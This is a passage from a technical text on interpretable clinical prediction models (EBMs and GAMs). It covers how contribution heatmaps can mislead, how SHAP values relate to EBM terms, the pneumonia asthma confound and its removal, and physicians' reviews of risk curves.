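The same check shows that the paper is inconsistent about troponin. It describes the troponin curve as contributing about +5 from 0 to 9 ng/mL, but both patients had 0.01 ng/mL and got a negative contribution. The curve probably drops steeply near zero, in a range too narrow to see on an axis that runs past 9. Readers would need an enlarged plot of that range to see whether a low troponin level lowers the estimate.

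### Why the intercept belongs in the picture

Patient 4's feature contributions nearly cancel, with +5 for a heart attack and −4 against. Without the intercept, the net score of +1 would give a probability of 73%. Adding the intercept of +3.5 raises the probability to 98.9%. In a model of a rare outcome with an intercept of −3.5, the same contributions would give 7.6%.

When contributions are centred, the intercept is the average score, which can be far from the log-odds of the average risk. Kucukakcali and colleagues describe it as the baseline risk of the whole group, but a log-odds of 3.5 is a probability of 97%, and only about 62% of the patients had a heart attack. If those patients scored +8 on average and the other 38% scored −4, for example, the average score would be about 3.4. Patient 4's bars therefore show how this patient differs from an average score that is already very high,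 rather than from even odds.

The intercept can contribute more to a prediction than everything else combined. In an example from InterpretML's guide *Group Importances*, the intercept contributes 151.9 of a predicted 188.5, while blood pressure subtracts 0.02 and age adds 0.04.

### The data behind the curves

The records come from a public dataset, *An Extensive Dataset for the Heart Disease Classification System* (Maghdid and Rashid, 2022), which contains 1,319 cases with eight inputs and a yes-or-no outcome. According to the first version of the dataset's page, the collectors compared the data with patient files in the hospital archive and interviewed patients and specialists. Neither version of the page gives the criteria for diagnosing a heart attack or the time between the first symptoms and the blood test.

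The dataset's size and collection date are uncertain. Kucukakcali and colleagues report a total of 1,319 patients, but their counts of 806 with heart attacks and 500 without add up to 1,306, and they do not account for the other 13. They say the data were collected in 2018. *Heart Attack Dataset* (Hassan, 2022) describes data with the same eight features, collected at Zheen hospital in Erbil between January and May 2019. If the two datasets contain the same patients, one of the dates is wrong.

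On the 20% of the data held back for testing, the EBM had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.88 for logistic regression. Its reported error rates correspond to nine mistakes among 262 patients: five missed heart attacks and four false alarms. A second version with eight interaction terms had the same accuracy. It detected about one more heart attack and raised about one more false alarm, so leaving out the interactions made almost no difference here.

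These results probably overstate how well the model would perform elsewhere. Doctors use troponin, the model's most important feature, to diagnose heart attacks, so the outcome may partly depend on it. Nobody tested the model at another hospital, and the share of heart attacks in the data is very high. If only 10% of a hospital's patients had heart attacks and nothing else differed, the intercept would have to fall by about 2.7. Patient 4's probability of a heart attack would then be about 96%, and the estimated chance of no heart attack would rise from 0.3% to 4%.

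### What a reviewer would look up

A doctor reviewing Patient 4 would start with CK-MB, because the prediction depends on it. The paper gives the unit for CK-MB as kU/L in one place and U/L in another, which differ by a factor of 1,000. Some laboratories instead measure the mass of CK-MB, in ng/mL. The normal range also varies. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) includes a table of 22,404 hospital patients in which the laboratory's upper limit of normal for CK-MB averaged 9.4, with a standard deviation of 18.9. A value of 21.51 could be more than twice one laboratory's limit and within another's normal range.

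The exact value matters because the CK-MB curve jumps from negative to positive at about 20 U/L, just below Patient 4's result. A value slightly below the jump would have turned the contribution from +5 to negative and lowered the estimate to less than 69%. With a contribution of −4, roughly what Patient 1's figures suggest for a very low CK-MB, the estimate would have been 4%.

The display could hide a wrong unit. *EBM Internals* explains that the highest bin of a numerical feature extends to infinity, so an impossible value gets the same contribution as an ordinary high one. If someone entered Patient 1's CK-MB of 1.42 as 1,420, the model would use the contribution at the top of the curve, about +7, and the estimate would rise from under 1% to over 99%. The bar would look like that of any patient with a high CK-MB, so a reviewer could spot the mistake only from the raw value beside it.

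A reviewer would next check when the blood was drawn. Troponin takes time to rise after a heart attack, so a low result soon after the pain begins is weak evidence against one. The model has no feature for time, so the contribution of −4 is the same whether the test came one hour or twelve hours after the first symptoms. Kucukakcali and colleagues warn that the model could miss heart attacks in patients who arrive early, and they recommend repeat tests.

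A repeat troponin test could change the doctor's view without changing the model's estimate. A clearly higher second result supports the prediction. If troponin is still 0.01 many hours later, the doctor has reason to doubt the prediction and look for another source of CK-MB, such as injured skeletal muscle. But the model accepts only one troponin value, so entering another 0.01 leaves the estimate at 99.7%. *Retrospective validation of a machine learning clinical decision support tool* describes an algorithm called MI3 that uses the change in troponin directly and cannot make a prediction without two results in sequence.

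The doctor would also look at the electrocardiogram, which is new evidence because the model does not use it. The estimate already includes the raised CK-MB, so the doctor should not count it again.

### Three patients on one grid

A bar chart works well for showing one patient's contributions. To compare several patients, software can draw a heatmap with one row per patient and one column per term. **The model, patients and numbers in the grid below are all invented**, and the model has one interaction term. Each cell shows the raw value, with the contribution in brackets.

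| Patient | Intercept | Troponin (ng/mL) | Age | Systolic pressure (mmHg) | Glucose (mg/dL) | Heart rate | Age × heart rate | Total | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −1.5 | 0.90 (+3.0) | 71 (+0.3) | 128 (−0.1) | 110 (−0.1) | 76 (−0.1) | 71, 76 (0.0) | +1.5 | 81.8% |
| B | −1.5 | 0.01 (−0.8) | 34 (−0.9) | 122 (−0.1) | 95 (−0.1) | 112 (+0.4) | 34, 112 (−0.3) | −3.3 | 3.6% |
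| C | −1.5 | 0.01 (−0.8) | 78 (+0.4) | 94 (+0.4) | 210 (+0.4) | 112 (+0.4) | 78, 112 (+0.4) | −0.3 | 42.6% |

To colour the grid, the software does the following:

1. Find the largest log-odds number in the grid, ignoring its sign. Here it is 3.3, in patient B's total.
2. Make zero white, +3.3 the darkest red and −3.3 the darkest blue.
3. Colour every log-odds cell in proportion, including the intercept and the total. Patient A's troponin gets 91% of full red, and a contribution of +0.4 gets 12%.

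Patient A's row has one dark red cell, for troponin, and the other cells are nearly white. Patient C's row has a pale blue cell for troponin and five faint pink ones. A doctor can see that A's predicted risk depends mostly on one blood test, which is worth repeating, and that C's comes from small contributions by several features.

The raw values let the doctor compare each cell with the record and see why a cell is white. White usually means that the patient's value has an average effect, but it can also mean that the value is missing or is a category that never occurred in training. EBM tables have separate entries for these two cases, and in *EBM Internals* both entries are zero. Without the raw value, a normal result and a missing one could look the same.

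### How an accurate grid can mislead

A heatmap can mislead even when every number in it is correct. One common cause is assigning white to the wrong value. Plotting software often stretches its colours from the lowest number to the highest, which puts white at the midpoint. In the invented grid, the feature columns run from −0.9 to +3.0, so white would fall at +1.05. All five terms that raise patient C's risk are below that value and would be blue.

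Separate scales for each column or row can make contributions of very different sizes look equally strong. If each column had its own scale, patient C's glucose (+0.4) would be as dark as patient A's troponin (+3.0). With a separate scale for each row, patient C's troponin (−0.8) would also be as dark as patient A's, because it is the largest contribution in its row. One scale for the whole grid avoids this problem but makes small contributions hard to see.

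Designers may respond by clipping the scale, giving every contribution beyond some limit the same darkest colour. With a limit of 1, patient A's +3.0 would look like +1.0, and someone judging by colour would estimate A's risk at about 38% instead of 82%. Clipping at 4 would make Patient 4's +5 and −4 look equal in size. Marking the clipped cells and printing their numbers is safer.

Sorting can also mislead. Nori and colleagues point out that sorting contributions can show which features mattered most for one patient. In a grid, sorting each row separately would put different features in the same column, so readers couldn't compare patients by looking down a column. Sorting the columns by average size keeps the features aligned but pushes rare ones to the end. Suppose a condition affects one patient in a hundred and adds 3 to the score of anyone who has it. Because contributions are centred,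 everyone else gets about −0.03, and the average size is only 0.06. That is smaller than the average for any column in the invented grid, even though the condition can decide the prediction for a patient who has it.

Displays often leave out the end of the list. InterpretML's summary plot, for example, shows only the 15 most important terms. Leaving out small contributions can also hide a risk that they add up to. If the invented grid showed only contributions of at least 0.5 in absolute value, patient C would have a single blue cell, for troponin. The intercept and that cell add up to −2.3, or a 9% risk, but the model's full prediction for C is 43%. A column for "all other terms", with +2.0 for this patient, would make the row add up to the full prediction.

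Some designers remove interaction terms from the display by splitting each one equally between its two features. Heart rate would then contribute +0.25 for patient B and +0.6 for patient C, although both have a heart rate of 112. Neither number is on the heart rate curve, so the doctor can no longer check the cell against the curve. The doctor also couldn't tell from the display why the same heart rate contributes more for C.

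Splitting a pair's contribution between its two features matters most when pairs account for much of the prediction. In *Metabolomic Classification of Myalgic Encephalomyelitis/Chronic Fatigue Syndrome via Explainable Ensemble Learning*, Yagin, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained EBMs on blood measurements from 197 people, and 14 of the 15 most important terms were pairs. The leading pair was proline and indole-3-lactate, though neither substance alone differed significantly between patients and healthy people. When the researchers removed all the pairs, neither substance was among the 15 most important terms, and the AUROC fell from 0.940 to 0.882. A heatmap that split the pair would credit proline with an effect that depends on indole-3-lactate. With so few people and more than 6,000 possible pairs, the pairs the model selected may not replicate in new data, but giving each pair its own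 column at least shows a doctor which combination to question.

### Equal colours, unequal changes in risk

Patients B and C have the same shade of pink for heart rate because it adds 0.4 to both scores, which multiplies the odds by about 1.5. The effect on risk differs, as it did for diabetes in the logistic regression example. Heart rate adds about 1 percentage point to B's risk and about 9 to C's.

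It may seem better to colour the cells by percentage points, but a contribution has no fixed size on that scale. Start with Patient 4's intercept, which alone gives 97.1%, and add the two main contributions in either order:

| Order | Change from CK-MB | Change from troponin | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CK-MB first | +2.9 points | −1.1 points | 98.9% |
| Troponin first | +61.1 points | −59.3 points | 98.9% |

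CK-MB's effect on the predicted probability seems almost irrelevant or decisive depending on the order in which the features are added, but it adds 5 to the log-odds in either order. A reasonable compromise is to colour the cells by log-odds and give a probability only for the total.

### When a contribution is also a SHAP value

Clinical papers often show heatmaps of SHAP values, most of them for black-box models. For an EBM without interaction terms, SHAP values equal the model's own feature contributions if the SHAP software is applied to the log-odds score, fills in unknown features with values from patients in general, and averages over the same set of patients (the background) as the EBM.

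The score is

s(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Let mᵢ be the average of fᵢ over the background patients. While feature i is unknown, it adds mᵢ to the expected score. Once it is known, it adds fᵢ(xᵢ), and no other part of the sum changes. The difference is the same whichever features are already known, so averaging over all orders leaves it unchanged:

SHAP value of feature i = fᵢ(xᵢ) − mᵢ

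This is the centred contribution. If the background data are the training patients and the curves are already centred on them, mᵢ is zero and the SHAP value equals the number in the table.

Changing the background changes the SHAP values but not the prediction. Suppose CK-MB contributes −3 on average among people without heart attacks. Compared with them, Patient 4's CK-MB would have a SHAP value of +8 instead of +5. *Explaining Non-Parametric Additive Models* (2025) recommends treating SHAP values as explanations of the difference between a patient's score and the average score of a stated background, so a heatmap should name the background it uses.

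Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, proved that the equality holds even when features are strongly correlated. They also tested it on a GAM trained with InterpretML. For the feature they plotted, the values from standard SHAP software, which approximates the average, lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

The equality can fail if the software fills in unknown features only with values that fit the patient's known features. For example, a table might contain the same troponin result in two columns, with a model that uses only the first. For one patient, the first column contributes +3 and the second contributes 0. Under this method, each column gets a SHAP value of 1.5, because knowing either one reveals the other. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) calls such explanations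 "true to the data", and calls those that fill in values from patients in general "true to the model". A doctor who wants to see the contributions the model added up needs the second kind.

Interaction terms complicate the relation, because SHAP values have no separate place for them. Take a table f for features a and b. If a becomes known before b, the expected value of the table moves from its overall average to its average for this patient's a. If a becomes known after b, the value moves from the average for this patient's b to the patient's own cell. The mean of the two changes is what a receives from the table:

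½ × (patient's cell + average for this a − average for this b − overall average)

Feature a gets exactly half of the cell if the other three numbers are zero. *Computing SHAP Efficiently Using Model Structure Information* (2023) states this equal split for independent features if the interaction term contains no single-feature effects.

The table for diabetes and kidney disease from the section on training shows how halving can fail when a table hasn't been purified. It holds 1 for patients with both conditions and 0 for everyone else, and all four combinations are equally common. For a patient with diabetes alone, the entry is 0, so halving gives each feature 0. SHAP values are instead calculated from averages, which are 0.5 for people with diabetes, 0 for people without kidney disease, and 0.25 overall. Diabetes therefore gets +0.125, and the absence of kidney disease gets −0.375. Halving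 gives the same values if the table is purified first.

Even a correct split loses information. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) gives an example in which two features have equal SHAP importance, although one acts alone and the other acts partly through interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg add that a feature can have a SHAP value of zero because the effects of its several interactions cancel. In a heatmap of SHAP values, that feature's cell would be white, and a doctor would have no reason to check its value in the record. Separate columns for the interaction terms would show the opposing effects.

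## Pneumonia deaths: a misleading asthma effect found and removed

The asthma effect in the pneumonia records is the standard example of a feature contribution that accurately describes the model but is dangerous to act on. Researchers first found it in the 1990s, in a project that compared computer models for deciding which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained an EBM on the same records and found the asthma effect again, along with similar effects the first project had missed.

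### The neural network that stayed out of the clinic

The project, based at the University of Pittsburgh, aimed to identify patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Its data covered 14,199 adults with pneumonia in 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, of whom 1,542 (10.9%) died. The data included 46 features for each patient, including age, other illnesses, blood tests and X-ray findings. The researchers trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

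Caruana and colleagues recall that neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one pneumonia dataset, the neural network had an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. On the dataset described here, its lead over logistic regression was about 0.02. Another method learned if-then rules, which were less accurate but readable. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

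Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so the rule was unsuitable for deciding whom to send home. The team assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for example by retraining without the asthma feature, but they had no way to list what else the network had learned. If pregnant women also received especially aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk too, and they had found no rule that would reveal this. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but that mistake was a single visible weight that they could change.

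The choice may have sacrificed little accuracy. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods by the death rate among the patients each one predicted were most likely to survive. For every method, when about 30% of patients were selected, fewer than 1.5% of those selected died. Across the range examined, the eight methods' error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

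The asthma rule is known from later accounts. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, describe the rule-learning program and print some of its rules, but not that one. They do point out the weakness behind it. Every patient in the data was in hospital, so a model trained on them predicts death under hospital care. Using the model to send people home assumes that low-risk inpatients would do just as well at home.

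### Why asthma looked protective

An invented example shows how a true pattern can give the wrong answer:

| Patients | Care | Risk of death |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without asthma | Ordinary ward | 11% |
| With asthma | Intensive care | 9% |
| With asthma | Treated at home | 20% |

Hospital records contain only the first two rows. The odds of death are 0.124 without asthma and 20% lower, at 0.099, with it. An accurate model therefore scores asthma patients 0.22 lower than similar patients without asthma. The decision to admit patients or send them home depends on the third row, but collecting the data for that row would be unethical.

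Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the project's doctors thought the pattern was "probably" real. They explained that people with asthma watch their breathing and seek help sooner, and that hospitals treat them as high-risk patients from the start. The 2015 paper says more definitely that these patients usually went straight to intensive care, but neither account gives figures for how they were treated.

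Selection could also contribute to the effect. If doctors admit people with asthma even when their pneumonia is mild, the asthma patients in a hospital database will be less ill than the others in ways that 46 features may not capture. Either way, the records cannot show that asthma patients would be safe at home.

Caruana adds that the same model could be right for an insurer who wants to predict how many patients will survive under existing care. The insurer should keep the asthma effect because it makes the forecast more accurate.

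### The same records in an EBM

Caruana and colleagues called their 2015 model a GA2M, a GAM with pairwise interactions. It had one term for each of the 46 features, plus ten interaction terms chosen from 1,035 possible pairs. They compared it with other methods on the pneumonia data and on a much larger dataset of hospital readmissions.

| Method | AUROC, pneumonia deaths | AUROC, readmission |
| --- | --- | --- |
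| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| GAM without pairs | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| EBM with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The EBM had the highest AUROC on the pneumonia data, but with only 451 deaths in the test set, chance could shift each AUROC by about 0.01. Part of its lead over logistic regression came from how the features were represented. Medical experts had divided age and the laboratory values into ranges for logistic regression, and when Caruana and colleagues trained an EBM on the same ranges, its AUROC fell by about 0.01. The result supports the modest claim that using a readable model did not reduce accuracy here.

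The asthma term was now a small graph with two levels, and the level for asthma was lower. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain had the same suspicious shape, with both conditions lowering the predicted risk. The 1990s team had worried about undiscovered patterns like these, and both had been in their data. Post-hoc methods developed since then could probably reveal the same effects in a neural network, but correcting them would be harder because no single part of a network holds the asthma effect.

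Some graphs exposed problems in the data. The heart rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and when the researchers checked, they found no patients in that range. The database stored normal and missing heart rates as zero, which affected 91% of patients. The age curve had small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first might reflect retirement and a change of insurance, but they could not rule out overfitting or a correlated feature.

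To repair the model, they propose either setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Suppose 10% of patients have asthma and the gap is 0.22, as in the example above. In a centred table, asthma patients get −0.20 and everyone else gets +0.02. Setting both entries to zero leaves the average score unchanged and gives both groups in the example a risk of 10.8%.

That is still well below the 20% that the asthma patients would face at home. To reach 20%, their score would have to be about 0.7 higher than that of the other patients, and that number can't be estimated from the records. Deleting the term removes the misleading reduction in predicted risk, but the model still has no information about how dangerous asthma is without treatment, so an expert has to provide it.

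### Readmission: six terms out of 4,456

The paper's second study tested whether the method still worked with thousands of features. The model predicted apparently unplanned returns to hospital within 30 days of discharge, for which American hospitals pay penalties when they are too common. Caruana and colleagues trained it on 195,901 patients from 2011 and 2012 and tested it on 100,823 from 2013, of whom about 9% came back. With 3,956 features and 4,456 terms, training took two to three days on ten computers. The EBM was about as accurate as boosted trees.

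Nobody can read 4,456 graphs, so the researchers ranked the contributions for individual patients and showed the six that raised each patient's risk most. These are the rankings for two high-risk patients:

| Rank | Patient 1 (risk 93.3%) | Patient 2 (risk 92.6%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Hospital stays ever: +0.31 | Prednisone: +0.33 |
| 2 | Stays in last 12 months: +0.30 | Etoposide: +0.31 |
| 3 | Stays in last 6 months: +0.28 | Mesna: +0.25 |
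| 4 | Stays in last 3 months: +0.21 | Doxorubicin: +0.25 |
| 5 | Amoxicillin: +0.20 | Dexamethasone: +0.21 |
| 6 | Verapamil: +0.19 | Ondansetron: +0.18 |
| Sum | +1.49 | +1.54 |

A doctor can quickly make sense of both lists. Patient 1 keeps coming back to hospital and may have an infection that antibiotics are not clearing. Patient 2 is receiving aggressive chemotherapy and drugs that limit its side effects.

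The lists still leave out most of the calculation. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that six terms cannot fully explain a prediction. If the starting point is the average readmission rate of 8.91%, the six terms alone would raise each patient's risk to only about 30%, and the remaining 4,450 terms would account for the rise from there to 93%. The paper also understates the effect of the six terms for patient 2. It says they triple the odds, but a sum of 1.54 multiplies the odds by 4.7.

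A third patient has a predicted risk of 8.7%, slightly below average. The six largest upward contributions add up to +0.20, so the other terms must outweigh them to bring the risk below average. A display that ranks only the contributions that raise risk would show a reviewer six reasons for concern about a patient with a typical predicted risk.

Four of patient 1's bars also reflect overlapping events. A stay last month counts towards the totals for three months, six months, twelve months and all time, so a reviewer should not treat the bars as four independent warnings.

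Patient 2 shows the asthma problem in reverse. Etoposide, a cancer drug, adds 0.31 to the score because the people who receive it are seriously ill. A doctor who stopped the drug because of this bar would make the same mistake as one who sent an asthma patient home because of a negative bar.

### Looking for the marks of treatment

The asthma effect is easy to question because most people know asthma is bad for the lungs. The same distortion can occur in part of the curve for a laboratory test, where only a specialist might notice it. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) developed a way to search for such distortions automatically.

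They first measured the three suspicious effects in the pneumonia data. The last column below shows the risk after each change in odds for a patient whose risk would otherwise be 11%.

| History | Change in odds of death | Risk instead of 11% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chest pain | More than 30% lower | Under 8.0% |
| Asthma | 20% lower | 9.0% |
| Chronic lung disease | 18% lower | 9.2% |

In an additive model these effects combine, so a patient with all three would have a predicted risk of at most 5.4%, half that of a patient with none.

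Lengerich and colleagues attribute all three effects to more aggressive care for people with chronic conditions. This explanation is less convincing for chest pain. Cooper and colleagues list the feature as pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that is often a symptom of the pneumonia itself. Patients with this pain may have come to hospital early or had a different type of infection. A reviewer who sees an effect in an implausible direction should therefore treat the first good explanation as a hypothesis.

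For laboratory values, they look for jumps in the curve caused by treatment thresholds. The risk of death from kidney failure, for example, should rise smoothly as waste products build up in the blood, so a sudden drop suggests a treatment threshold. If doctors follow the threshold only loosely, the drop becomes gradual and the curve has a hump, with the highest risk among patients who narrowly miss treatment. Simulations of four types of treatment benefit, each with strict and loose thresholds, produced these two shapes.

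The test for jumps replaces a small piece of the curve around a possible threshold with a sloping line. It then compares how well the two versions fit the patients' outcomes:

T = log-likelihood with the jump − log-likelihood with the line

In an invented example, 30 of 100 patients just below a threshold died, as did 20 of 100 just above it. A curve with a jump predicts death rates of 30% and 20%, while a smooth curve predicts about 25% for both groups. T is then 1.3, so the outcomes are about four times as probable under the curve with the jump. With ten times as many patients and the same death rates, T would be 13.4, which would overwhelmingly favour the jump. A small positive T is weak evidence of a real jump, because a curve usually fits the patients it was trained on slightly better than a smoothed copy does. Lengerich and colleagues repeat the calculation on resampled patients to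 get a confidence interval for T.

The test for reversals finds the points where the curve switches between rising and falling. It keeps humps and ignores valleys, because a valley usually marks a healthy range, as with body temperature.

### Creatinine, sodium and three decades of intensive care

Lengerich and colleagues then trained EBMs on three versions of MIMIC, a public database of intensive care patients at one Boston hospital. The versions contain 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospital stays.

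Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. Two widely used severity scores, APACHE II and SOFA, have a threshold at 3.5 mg/dL, and APACHE II treats higher values as more dangerous. In the newest MIMIC data, the risk of death instead peaked at about that value and was lower above it. Use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a slow form of dialysis, rose sharply at creatinine levels of 3 and 6 mg/dL. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that the treatment works and that patients with moderately raised creatinine might benefit from it too.

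The fall may also occur because many people with very high creatinine have been on dialysis for years and may be in intensive care for something else, whereas a value of 4 can mean that the kidneys have just failed. The curve alone is not enough to distinguish this explanation from a treatment effect.

The risk curve for sodium has a similar hump. Risk rises on both sides of the healthy range of 135 to 145 mEq/L, but starts to fall above 150. Patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. The fall coincides with greater use of water and electrolyte replacement. A triage system built on this model would rank severely dehydrated patients below mildly affected ones because the severe cases had received better treatment.

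The comparison across versions suggests that some of these patterns faded as care changed:

| Feature | Pattern | Change over time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blood urea nitrogen | Steep rise in risk from 20 to 35 mg/dL | Much weaker |
| Age | Jumps at 50, 55, 60 and 80 | Only the jump at 80 remains |
| Sodium | Risk falls above 150 mEq/L | Present in all three versions |
| Creatinine | Risk falls at very high values | Stronger in the newest version |

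Better care could reasonably explain the first two rows, but the newest version also has three times as many stays as the oldest, and more data tends to smooth the curves. Lengerich and colleagues say that proving a causal link between thresholds and deaths would require prospective studies.

### Why checking the record does not catch it

Suppose a doctor reviews a pneumonia patient and sees a pale blue cell for asthma, with a contribution of −0.20. The doctor confirms from the record that the patient has asthma. The cell accurately shows asthma's contribution to the model's prediction, and the input is correct, so the prediction passes the check and the doctor may send the patient home.

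The check fails because the contribution describes the risk of past patients under the care they received. To use it safely, the doctor has to ask what that care was and whether this patient will get the same. If the prediction helps decide the patient's care, a negative contribution is no reason to withhold that care. Nothing in a heatmap prompts these questions, and a busy reviewer is unlikely to work through them for every patient. It makes more sense for specialists to look for misleading terms before anyone uses the model, as the physicians in the next case did by going through every curve.

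### Where a deleted effect can hide

The simplest remedy seems to be to remove asthma from the data and train the model again. This can make the problem worse, because other features carry some of the same information. For an ordinary linear model with two features, leaving out the second changes the expected weight of the first to

β₁ + β₂ × cov(x₁, x₂) / var(x₁)

where β₁ and β₂ are the true weights, cov is the covariance of the two features and var is the variance of the first. *Hybrid additive modeling with partial dependence for supervised regression and dynamical systems* (2023) gives an example with true weights of −0.5 and 1, a covariance of 2.25 and a variance of 2. The first weight becomes −0.5 + 1.125 = +0.625, so a feature that lowers the outcome now seems to raise it.

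The pneumonia data include wheezing, which is common in asthma. Suppose 40% of patients who wheeze have asthma, compared with 5% of those who don't wheeze. For yes-or-no features, the fraction in the formula is the difference between these shares, 0.35. If wheezing truly adds 0.10 and asthma subtracts 0.22, removing the asthma feature lowers the weight for wheezing to about 0.10 − 0.35 × 0.22 = 0.02. Wheezing then looks harmless, even in patients who do not have asthma, and no graph looks odd enough for a doctor to question. The formula is only approximate on the log-odds scale, but the direction of the error is the same.

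In *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana (2017) advises keeping suspicious features in the data during training and deleting their terms afterwards. The asthma term then absorbs much of the misleading effect, and developers can see this effect before they delete the term. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) supports this advice by showing, for linear models, that removing one misleading feature can increase the weight on another.

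Deleting the term after training is better, but asthma can still affect the model's predictions. Boosting spreads an effect across overlapping features, so the terms for wheezing and chronic lung disease may already include some of asthma's effect. The pneumonia data also include a count of each patient's diseases, from 0 to 10, and asthma is one of the ten. Asthma therefore still changes a patient's count, and possibly their score, after its own term is deleted. Any interaction term that includes asthma also needs attention. Caruana warns against sham editing, in which someone flattens a curve but moves its effect into an interaction table, so the graph looks better while the predictions stay the same.

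A stricter approach is to force the predictions to be uncorrelated with asthma. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) examines this kind of constraint and warns that it also discards real signal, sometimes so much that accuracy collapses. In the pneumonia model, it could remove some of the real risk associated with wheezing along with asthma's misleading protective effect. Deleting the asthma term and then inspecting the related terms seems more sensible, but it requires judgement about each one.

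### Editing curves by hand

GAM Changer is a free tool for making such edits without writing code. A team that included two physicians built it (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022, *Interpretability, Then What?*). It displays one curve at a time. The user selects part of the curve and can drag it up or down, draw a straight line across it, level it with a neighbouring value, make it only rise or only fall, or set it to zero.

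Three panels help users to see the consequences:

- The metric panel recalculates accuracy after every edit, for all patients, for those in the selected range or for a subgroup such as women.
- The feature panel compares the affected patients with everyone else and lists the features on which they differ most. This can alert the user to correlated features, but it does not correct them.
- The history panel saves each edit with a note of the reason, and the user can undo any of them.

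The team used it on an EBM trained on the same pneumonia records. A machine-learning researcher made the edits during a video call with a physician. They deleted the asthma effect. They also levelled the age curve after 100, where it had dropped so steeply that centenarians had about the same predicted risk as people 30 years younger. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.0004, but among the 28 patients affected, the model now wrongly predicted death for two who had survived. The feature panel showed that the edit mostly affected women.

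A physician directly edited the curves of a second model, which covered 26,564 children and predicted whether they would receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physician flattened a dip in risk between 103 and 104°F, which might have arisen because doctors waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The physician commented, "Taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer."

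The physician kept an odd-looking plateau in the curve for breathing rate because many children with moderately fast breathing have asthma or bronchiolitis and do not need treatment for sepsis.

These edits deliberately move the model's predictions away from the outcomes in the records, so accuracy on those records cannot show whether the edits are improvements. They also favor false alarms over missed cases. That is easy to defend for sepsis but harder for pneumonia, where a false alarm can mean an unnecessary hospital stay. Caruana and colleagues note that hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems, and many of the very old patients whose risk the edit raised may be among them.

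Wang and colleagues evaluated the tool with seven data scientists, who each spent about an hour editing a model of loan repayments. They rated it 6.1 out of 7 for ease of use and 7 out of 7 for enjoyment. All seven already worked with GAMs and had answered an advertisement on InterpretML's website for reporting issues, so they were a sympathetic audience.

Their edits revealed more than their ratings. The model gave slightly worse scores to applicants with almost no debt, and five of the seven thought this made sense, since such people have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five raised the scores anyway, one because they thought people should not be penalized for having no debt. A third kept the overall trend and smoothed out only small bumps in the curve, and a fourth wanted to ask a finance expert first. Physicians might disagree in the same way about a curve for age or creatinine,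 but the study did not test whether two physicians would make the same edits.

It also did not measure any effect on patients. Wang and colleagues planned to adapt the edited sepsis model for a large hospital and monitor it over time, which could show whether hand-edited curves lead to better care.

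## Intensive care readmission: physicians inspect every risk curve

In the pneumonia and sepsis models, physicians changed the curves that looked odd to them. A team at University Hospital Münster in Germany instead judged every term of an EBM and removed the ones it did not trust. The model estimates a patient's risk of returning to intensive care within three days of leaving. Such an inspection only works if doctors can read the curves, and researchers at the hospital first tested whether they could.

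### Twelve doctors and eight terms

In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) gave twelve doctors a questionnaire about eight terms of an EBM. The doctors all worked in the hospital's anaesthesiology and intensive care department; four had a scientific background, four were specialists and four were residents. A ten-minute video introduced them to the method. The model predicted death in hospital using the mean and standard deviation of 17 measurements from the first 48 hours of intensive care. The data came from MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston database.

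Four of the terms were single-feature curves and four were pair tables. For each type, the researchers included some terms that followed medical knowledge and some that contradicted it. On each graph, the doctors read the contribution for a given value and found a value that would give a stated contribution. They then answered yes or no to three to five statements about the graph, for example that a breathing rate of 35 carries a lower risk than a rate of 30. Finally, they said whether they would keep the term in the model and how certain they were that they had understood it.

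| Doctors | Values read correctly | Statements judged correctly | Median certainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific background | 89% | 82% | Certain |
| Specialists | 100% | 89% | Between "certain" and "slightly uncertain" |
| Residents | 84% | 78% | Slightly uncertain |
| All | 91% of 192 | 83% of 360 | Certain |

The 83% overstates what the doctors knew, because guessing alone would give about 50%. If the doctors guessed whenever they didn't know an answer, they knew about two-thirds of the answers. The doctors with a scientific background were the most certain, yet they misjudged almost one statement in five. Hegselmann and colleagues warn that doctors may overestimate how well they understand the graphs.

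Most errors in reading values were slips, such as taking the number from the neighbouring bin. They were most common on the single-feature curves for standard deviations, such as how much a patient's oxygen saturation varied. Many patients have standard deviations close to zero, so the training program creates very narrow bins there, which may explain some of the slips.

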